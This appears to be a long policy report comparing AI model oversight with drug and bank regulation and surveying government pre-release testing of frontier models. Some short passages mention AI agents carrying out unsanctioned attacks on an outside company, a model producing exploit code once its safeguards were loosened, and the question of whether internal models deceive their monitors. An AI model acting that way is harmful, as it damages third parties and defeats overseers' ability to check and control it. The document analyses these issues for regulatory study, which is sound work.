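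Journalists often need anonymous sources to report on secret work, and two dozen is a lot. The companies' replies didn't dispute the main points. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

The claim is hard to test because "far more powerful" has no defined scale. In METR's October assessment, the strongest unreleased Anthropic model was 4.1 index points ahead of the best public one, or less than two months of progress at the company's recent pace. The staff may have seen something newer by late November, meant abilities that an index measures badly, or been describing how the models felt to use. Readers cannot tell from the article which explanation is right.

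Mills does cite some public evidence. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Together with OpenAI's manuscripts, this proof leaves little doubt that internal models are extraordinarily good at mathematics. But this evidence does not show whether those models deceive their monitors. To judge that, an outside tester would need the models' records, including cases where the monitoring worked.

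### High scores and ordinary work

For most hidden models, outsiders get at best a few benchmark scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested how much such scores reveal about real work. It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans.

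On this work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. A reader could not have predicted this gap from Epoch AI's capability index, on which the two models are roughly level.

One organisation judged the work by its own standards, so another employer might rank the models differently. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. But anyone with access to the public models could have found these weaknesses by giving the models a week's work. Only the company's staff can test an internal model this way, so outsiders are more likely to assume wrongly that a high score means it would be a capable colleague.

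### Judging a claim about a hidden model

An announcement is good evidence only if the company would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a hidden model has a dangerous ability, and that the company would announce the ability 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not, through exaggeration or honest error. The announcement is three times as likely if the claim is true, so the outsider's odds should rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

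If an independent tester would confirm a real ability 90% of the time and wrongly confirm a missing one 10% of the time, a positive result multiplies the odds that the ability is real by nine, from 3:1 to 27:1, or about 96%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest outside test can be stronger evidence than a long announcement. A machine-checked proof has almost no chance of false confirmation, so the company's reputation hardly matters.

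Each new report can multiply the odds that a claim is true only if it is independent of the earlier ones. Reports from two dozen employees who all heard about the same alarming test should move the odds much less than reports from two dozen who each ran their own. A partner firm adds almost no evidence by repeating the company's figures, but it adds a good deal if it rewrites its own software because of them.

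A tester also has to examine the same model that the claim is about. A useful announcement therefore states the exact version, the safeguards in place, the amount of computing used, and the number of failed attempts. A company can publish all of this without revealing how it built the model or which flaws remain unfixed. If it also commits in advance to a date for releasing the evidence, as Anthropic did with its hashes, outsiders can at least check the claim later.

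## How drug and bank regulators deal with unequal information

A drug company knows more about its new pill than the doctors who will prescribe it, and a bank knows more about its loans than its depositors do. Governments have worked on both problems for decades. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a company prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Bank supervisors watch the whole company for as long as it is in business and spend little time approving products. AI regulation could borrow from either approach, and people have closely studied how both have failed.

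### What the FDA sees before a sale

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common drug for infections after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, uses the case to explain why Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring evidence that a drug was safe before it went on sale.

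The 1938 law still let companies give doctors unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, never reached American pharmacies, because an FDA medical officer thought the company had tested it too little. But according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets and given the drug to about 20,000 patients. Ten American babies were born with deformities as a result.

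Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company must show the FDA its laboratory results and a detailed plan before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop or change the tests. The company must then apply for permission to sell the drug and show that it is safe and that it works. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes the rules that make this second step hard to manipulate. The company must register every trial it intends to rely on and decide in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis.

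Seidman reports that Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages of paperwork for a product in 1938 and more than 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic in 1968.

An AI regulator could copy the fixed plan fairly easily. If Meta had been required to name the version of Llama 4 it would enter on LMArena before seeing any votes, it could not have tried 27 variants in private first. A rule like the FDA's would keep the work manageable because it covers only the trials a company relies on. Developers test their models constantly during training, and if they had to register every run, officials would receive far too many files to review. The harder problem is that a developer can change a model's training, tools and safeguards after the test, whereas a drug's chemical formula stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy.

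### The drug lag

Critics soon argued that the 1962 law kept good drugs from American patients, a delay they called the *drug lag*. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, measured it by comparing the United States with Britain, where approval was easier. *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), by Wardell and Lasagna, gives his figures for nine areas of medicine in the decade through 1971.

| | Britain | United States |
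|---|---|---|
| Drugs on sale there first, and later in the other country | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead for those drugs | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Drugs on sale only there at the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |

Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. The count doesn't show whether the missing drugs were any good, so Wardell and Lasagna also assessed each one. Cromolyn sodium, which helps to prevent asthma attacks, arrived in the United States five and a half years after Britain, and 55 other countries had it first. Their most striking example was a safer kind of sleeping pill. They estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died from sedative poisoning during the five years when Britain had approved such a pill and the United States had not. A third of those deaths, or about 1,200, might have been prevented if American doctors had switched to the new pill as readily as doctors in New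 Zealand did.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect of the whole law. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of the fall the law had caused, he fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

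n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X measures recent prescriptions, P measures recent spending on doctors, and N is the number of new drugs already introduced. Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs for a market of a given size, and that each year they close a fraction k of the gap between that stock and the one they have. He put k at about two thirds. With the later values of X and P, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

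Peltzman had only fifteen years of data to estimate an equation with four unknown numbers, so he checked the result against Britain. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain. From 1966 to 1971 it introduced 0.52 times as many, a relative fall of 54%. His equation implied a fall of 66% for the same years, so the British comparison supports a large effect, though a smaller one than he claimed. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the damage, because British companies also sold in the United States and would drop a drug if the American rules made it too expensive.

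Peltzman then estimated what the law cost consumers. By Seidman's account, they saved about $100 million a year by spending less on drugs that didn't work. But they lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because companies competed less. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

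At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. This was true, but Peltzman's equation already allowed for it. Their better point was that he counted all new drugs, while the number of really important ones had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that "important" was a matter of opinion, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a decline. The officials also denied that Americans were going without any valuable drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman notes that this was close to a tautology, since the FDA decided which drugs counted as known to be safe and effective.

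A year later the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew that denial and accepted that some drugs sold abroad would be an improvement. Several of his staff told Seidman that part of the delay came from one official who distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. For heart drugs, at least, a change of staff could shorten the lag even if the law stayed the same.

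Some of the critics' examples turned out badly. Peltzman told the Senate that practolol, a heart drug, was available in Britain but not in the United States. The drug later proved to damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. A government economist who reviewed the dispute concluded that the available evidence was not enough to judge the law's overall effect on consumers.

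The lag between countries did not last. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines. *FDA Approves Drugs Before EMA and Swissmedic, Comparison Finds* (Brennan, 2018) covers 134 drugs that American, European and Swiss regulators all approved between 2007 and 2016. The FDA was first for 66.4% of them. Its speed explains only part of that lead, because companies often apply in the United States first. Still, the FDA held that lead while requiring proof that a drug worked, which suggests that much of the earlier delay came from how officials ran the system.

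The dispute also shows why a regulator might be too cautious. A patient harmed by an approved drug can testify to Congress, but patients who die for lack of an unapproved one usually never learn that it could have saved them. The FDA's commissioner said in 1974 that his staff could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. An AI regulator would face the same pressure after an accident with a model it had allowed. If it delayed a model that could have helped hospitals fix flaws sooner, few people would notice.

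### What the FDA knew and doctors did not

Peltzman had assumed that doctors find out whether a drug works. Because demand for new drugs fell little in the four years after their launch, he concluded that few had been useless. But doctors can learn only from the evidence they see. Turner and colleagues later compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with what medical journals had published about the same trials. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

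| The FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. In the 11 trials that journals presented more favourably than the FDA did, the drug had failed on the main measure the company had chosen in advance, and the articles highlighted another result as if it had been the main one.

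Turner and colleagues also measured how much better patients did on the drug than on a placebo, using the effect size

g = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) / standard deviation

Turner and colleagues measured the drugs' benefit as an effect size, g, adjusted slightly for small trials. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the benefit looked about a third larger in the journals than in the files. The drugs still did better than placebo. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had turned them down.

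The FDA had the full record throughout and used it to decide which drugs companies could sell, but that record did not automatically reach the people prescribing them. For eight of the drugs, the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. An AI regulator that saw every internal test could leave the public just as badly informed if it published only its decision.

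Congress tried to fix this in 2007. As Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains, companies and researchers must post the results of most trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing the main measurements. They must do this whether the results are good or bad and whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Early-stage trials are exempt.

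Many companies and researchers ignored the law at first. IntuitionLabs cites two academic counts, in which 13.4% and later 40.9% of trials had reported results within the required year. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the site. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA's figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier two, because it counts trials that reported late as having reported, but compliance has clearly improved and is still poor.

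One likely reason is that the FDA rarely punishes anyone. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021. When campaigners asked the agency to start imposing fines, it refused to commit to doing so but agreed to publish the preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

Reporting became more accurate for newer antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs by the new study's count. The exaggeration in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Four drugs are a small sample, and the improvement can't be attributed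 to the law alone, because medical journals had started to require registration in 2005.

A similar law for AI would make companies post the result of every registered test, including the failures. Readers in October would have known how many of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI's model had failed to solve, without having to take the company's word for it. But a one-year deadline would be useless, because at Anthropic's recent pace a model falls 29 index points behind in a year, nearly six times the average gap between its internal and public models. The deadline would have to be the day of release, or a few weeks after staff begin to use the model.

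A company can also mislead the public about what a regulator has told it. When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains why, and until recently it kept most of these letters secret. In July 2025, the FDA cited research by its own staff, which found that companies left out 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness when they announced a rejection. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, companies left that out about 40% of the time. The agency published a first batch of letters that month and promised in September to release future ones promptly, along with 89 older ones.

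Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns companies that investors can now compare their statements with the FDA's own words and sue if the difference is misleading. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, writes that the letters can also help other companies learn from a failed application.

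Publishing an evaluator's letter in full would also work well for AI. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report might have learned from such a letter how close the company's private estimate was to a doubling. A company would choose its words more carefully if a government tester's letter were due out the same week. Any description of an unfixed flaw or a training method would still have to be cut from the letter, a problem that seldom arises with rejected drugs.

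### Approval when the product builds its successor

Several proposals would apply the FDA's basic rule, no sale without proof of safety, to AI. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a standard history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under this approach, which they call approval regulation, the government requires a minimum amount of experimentation and bases its licensing decision on the results.

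Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly. A regulator would struggle to define the product, since the same model can appear in many applications with different tools and safeguards. Nobody can list the possible harms of a general-purpose model or put probabilities on them, whereas a drug trial looks for effects in patients with a known disease. AI risks can also spread beyond the user, while a bad drug mostly hurts the person who takes it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into a company that had no part in the test. Different firms may train, adapt, host and sell a system, so it is unclear who should hold the licence. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval altogether, but they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules first, and from better tests.

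*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. It argues that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator would have only a few to examine, and that requiring approval would force companies to share what they know. It bases its proposal on how the US aviation authority certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing. During training, the regulator would write the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. The company would get a licence to deploy the model only after passing these tests, and would have continuing duties under the licence. The paper lists unsanctioned use inside the company as one of the proposal's five main challenges.

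That challenge comes from the biggest difference between AI and medicine. A drug company can't use an unapproved drug to discover the next one. It makes money only by selling the drug, so it hands over its data and waits. An AI company can immediately use an unapproved model for research, including to help build the model's successor. Refusing permission to sell the model would still hurt the company, because sales pay for computing. But the company would keep much of the benefit while it waited, and any danger from internal use would remain.

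Requiring approval only before a model goes on sale would also widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. The FDA aims to review an ordinary application in about ten months. If an AI regulator took as long while AI companies' staff kept using and improving their models, then at 29 index points a year the delay would add about 24 points to a gap that has averaged about 5. Even a 30-day review would add 2.4 points. Officials would know more than they do now, but voters would be judging AI by much older products.

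The FDA's review before human trials fits AI better. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days, during which the agency can object. If an AI company had to do the same before its staff could use a new model widely, the rule would delay staff and customers alike, so it would not widen the gap between them. The review would also take place before the model starts work on the next one. Thalidomide is the closest precedent, because it harmed Americans who took it before it was sold in the United States.

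A 30-day wait would still set a company back considerably in a close race, especially against rivals in countries without the rule. Officials would need to decide when testing a model turns into using it, a line that California and New York have left vague by using the word "extensively". They would also need to know what to look for during the 30 days.

### Supervising a company instead of a product

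Supervisors examine banks regularly because a bank can get into trouble at any time, even if it launches nothing new. American law generally requires a full examination of each bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. At the largest banks, the Federal Reserve and other agencies keep teams of examiners at work all year, some of them in the bank's own offices. Examiners can read internal documents, question staff and check individual loans without the bank's permission.

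Examiners give each bank a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, the quality of its loans, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market changes. They also send the bank formal findings describing problems it has to fix. The ratings and findings are confidential, and a bank that reveals its own rating breaks the law.

Banks also file detailed public accounts every quarter, usually within 30 days of the quarter's end. The figures are about a month old when they are filed and about four months old when the next set replaces them. That is often recent enough for a bank whose loans last for years. A report on AI capability on the same schedule could be almost 10 index points out of date, so an AI regulator would need examiners or live data more than a bank regulator does.

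Continuous examination suits internal models because examiners would not need a legal definition of release or deployment. If a company tested a model in January and its engineers changed the model in February, examiners would see both versions. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was a small version of this, but Anthropic had invited the team and could redact what the team wrote.

The case for confidentiality in bank supervision would apply only partly to AI. A bank can fail just because depositors hear that it might and rush to withdraw their money. Secrecy protects weak but sound banks from such runs. An AI model doesn't stop working when the public learns that it is dangerous, so this argument is much weaker for AI. Other reasons for secrecy remain, because criminals could learn from published findings which safeguards fail, and rivals could learn how to speed up their research.

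Bank examiners also have the advantage of a legal minimum for capital, measured in dollars, and can order a bank that falls below it to raise more. No law sets a minimum for the reliability of an AI company's safeguards, and experts would disagree about how to measure it.

### Not knowing and not acting

Two financial failures show that access to information is only part of the problem. Before 2008, regulators lacked important facts about derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Companies traded most derivatives privately. In 1998 Brooksley Born, the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether derivatives needed more oversight. The leaders of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

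The insurer AIG went on to guarantee more than $400 billion of other companies' debts through such contracts. When the housing market fell, its trading partners demanded cash that AIG didn't have. No agency had a full list of who owed what to whom, so officials could not tell which banks would fail if AIG did. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion in September 2008. Two years later Congress required companies to report these contracts to central databases.

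Regulators knew too little, partly because lawmakers had decided they didn't need to know more. The warning came ten years before the crisis, when reporting would have cost little. Internal AI models are in a similar position today, because no agency is known to have a complete list of the models AI companies use for research.

Silicon Valley Bank failed for almost the opposite reason. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and its published accounts showed the losses. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed it the next morning. When it failed, the bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*.

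The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that when supervisors found problems, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. It partly blamed a policy change, made after a 2018 law, that lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. The review also found, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. Supervisors already had the right to see whatever they wanted, so a new reporting law would have added little.

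One explanation, from testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), is that supervision had come to resemble management consulting. The testimony said examiners needed to focus their considerable existing powers on the core risks to a bank's finances. The one warning that matters can get lost in a list of 31. The same could easily happen with AI, where a regulator might receive hundreds of test results on bias, privacy, hacking and biology and miss a sudden rise in how much research the models do by themselves.

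Asking whether one more fact would have changed the decision helps to tell the two kinds of failure apart. A list of AIG's contracts probably would have changed it in 2007, but another report on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds probably would not have in 2023. The fix for missing information is a duty to report. Failure to act on information calls for deadlines, clear authority to restrict the company, and officials willing to use it. OpenAI's handling of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack was partly a failure of this second kind.

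Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve published a 114-page review, along with material it normally keeps confidential (Insurance Journal, *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure*, 2023). Readers could see what the bank's examiners had known and when. After an AI accident, the government would have no comparable record to publish, because no government examiner would have been inside the company.

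### When supervisors published their findings

In early 2009 investors did not know which big American banks were close to failing, and many assumed the worst of all of them. The Federal Reserve and other agencies examined the 19 largest under the same two economic forecasts, one of them a deep recession, and estimated how much each bank would lose. Contrary to their usual practice, they published the results for each bank by name.

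On 7 May, regulators announced that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years if the deeper recession occurred, and that ten of the 19 would need a combined $75 billion in extra capital. Those ten had until November to raise it, and the Treasury promised to cover any shortfall. Nine of them raised enough without more government money.

Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, studied how share prices reacted. They found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares fell further in banks whose shortfall was larger than investors had expected. The economists concluded that the tests helped to calm the panic by giving investors new information. The Treasury's promise must have helped too, and share prices alone don't show how much each contributed.

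Publishing test results can also mislead people if the test is too easy. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks, and only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Two of the largest Irish banks passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, mostly because of its banks.

Something close to the American test could work for AI. A government tester could examine each company's strongest internal model in the same month, using the same tasks and computing budget, and publish the results by company. Outsiders already assume that companies have better models than they sell, much as investors had guessed which banks were weak, but they don't know how much better those models are. METR's estimate for Anthropic surprised even informed people, and it covered only one company.

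An AI version of the 2009 bank stress tests would lack some of the conditions that made them a success. Bank losses and capital are both measured in dollars, so anyone could see what a shortfall meant and what would fix it. A low score on an AI safety test has no standard remedy. Companies would also train their models for a test they knew was coming, as they do with benchmarks. A published ranking of capability might also encourage the race that some officials want to slow down, because it would give free advertising to the company with the most powerful internal model.

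### When the law banned selective disclosure

Until 2000, American companies could tell a few favoured analysts and large investors about their profits before telling everyone else. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, thought this was unfair. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*, the SEC also worried that managers used information to win analysts' favour, and believed that new technology had made selective disclosure unnecessary. Under its Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), a company that deliberately gives important information to analysts or large investors must give it to the public at the same time. If the company discloses it by accident, it must publish it promptly.

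*SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* presents evidence that the rule hurt small firms, because other channels did not replace the private briefings. Investors who know less about a firm usually want a higher return for the risk, so it became more expensive for small firms to raise money. Analysts seem to have moved their attention to larger companies once they could no longer get an early look at the small ones. Knowledge at Wharton quotes an estimate that this lost coverage raised small companies' cost of capital by about 1.38 percentage points, or $1.38 million a year on $100 million of capital.

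A strict ban on selective disclosure would do serious harm if applied to AI. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations first so that they could repair their software. If it had been required to give everyone the same information at once, attackers would have learned about the flaws on the same day as the people trying to fix them. Outside testers such as METR might also learn less, because a company would hesitate to show them anything it also had to show its rivals.

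Regulation FD avoids some of this trouble by exempting people who agree to keep the information confidential. An AI rule could exempt testers and defenders in the same way, and require equal disclosure only of basic facts about a model, such as its existence, when staff began using it and its score on a common index. Those facts would help an official or a journalist far more than a criminal. Without such a rule, investors and large customers might get them months before the public does.

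Regulation FD will itself address part of this problem once an AI company's shares trade publicly in the United States. If Anthropic's managers then told a large shareholder about an unreleased model that could change the company's profits, and the shareholder had not promised confidentiality, they would have to tell the public too. But the rule only governs who hears the news a company decides to share, so a company that told no investor about the model would not break it.

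## Government access to models before release

The United States and Britain have small public bodies that test new AI models, often before any customer can use them. Companies give these bodies access voluntarily. EU officials can demand access by law, but mostly once a model is on the market. No government keeps examiners inside an AI company, the way bank supervisors keep them inside the largest banks.

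### The American agreements

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

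Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

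Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards, or none, so that testers can learn what the model itself can do. Astra refused most requests for exploit code under its standard safeguards but completed nearly all of them under looser ones. Government testers can therefore see abilities that ordinary customers never will. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, which may take place on classified systems.

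NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current job as leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons. These examples do not include how much a model speeds up AI research, although outsiders know less about that than about almost anything else.

### One model, two results

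The American and British institutes jointly tested o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, before its release on 5 December 2024, and published a detailed account on 18 December. Each institute gave o1 its own set of hacking challenges and compared it with models already on sale.

| Tester | Challenges | o1 solved | Best comparison model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
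| UK institute | "Apprentice" level, from a set of 47 | 36% | 46% |

In the American tests, the model scored ten points higher than its predecessors, a lead of only four challenges (18 solved instead of 14). In the other country's tests, which used different challenges, it scored ten points lower. The model also had trouble using the testers' tools until the institutes adjusted their software. They warned that they had limited time and that the results were preliminary.

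An official who received only one of these results could have misjudged o1. Early access is better than guessing, but a few weeks of testing by one team can leave a basic question unanswered.

### The classified framework

A second, much more secret American route dates from June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Taking part is voluntary, and the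 order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which helps to explain why its tests cover only hacking.

The 30 days run back from the restricted release, not the public one, so officials can have a model more than 30 days before voters do. Anthropic's first outside partners received Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the framework had existed then and Anthropic had given officials the full 30 days, they would have had the model from 8 March, a week or two after the company's staff. Paying customers got the related Fable 5 on 9 June, three months after officials would have had Mythos Preview.

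The public knows little about how the framework works. In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) reported on 3 August that a White House official said the details were final but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the document still unpublished on 10 September. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to see it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

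The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the need for secrecy but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation wants government-funded research centres to check the assessments. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their checks would take time out of a period of only 30 days, and the results would still be secret.

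### Britain's institute and the White House's request

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. Its budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year, according to figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025 and OpenAI signed one in July 2025, but neither is legally binding. AISI publishes more than the American centre does, including findings on Mythos and on Astra's unsanctioned attacks.

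In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) new models before release. It wanted to secure American systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

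The request may not be the whole explanation, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The Straits Times (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, cited a British newspaper's report of 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. As of December 2026, American companies may therefore show AISI their models early again, but they are not obliged to.

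The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it exposed a weakness that a bigger budget would not fix. Britain has the better-funded institute but almost none of the companies, so a request from a foreign government could cut off much of the institute's pre-release access to models.

### Powers in Europe

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a stronger legal position. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10^25 computing operations. Officials should therefore know that the largest models exist, even if their developers haven't announced them.

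The AI Office can ask for documents under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's software interface, or access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation.

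A developer needs no approval from the AI Office before launch, and the office does not test every model. Companies can also dispute whether the EU AI Act covers a model that only their staff use. The long wait for Mythos at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is not a fair test of the AI Office's powers, because it concerned a voluntary offer to a different body.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

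On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
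2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the faults it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord's first layer covers training, so as written the accord applies to internal models that the American government's own tests may miss. But the company hires the auditor, and the auditor's reports go to the company's directors. None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

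The accord has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord mentions that governments might later turn the measures into law. It also had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first directors' review by the January date. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet all these dates before anyone had examined a model.

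Congress has not agreed on firmer rules. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already under consideration. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

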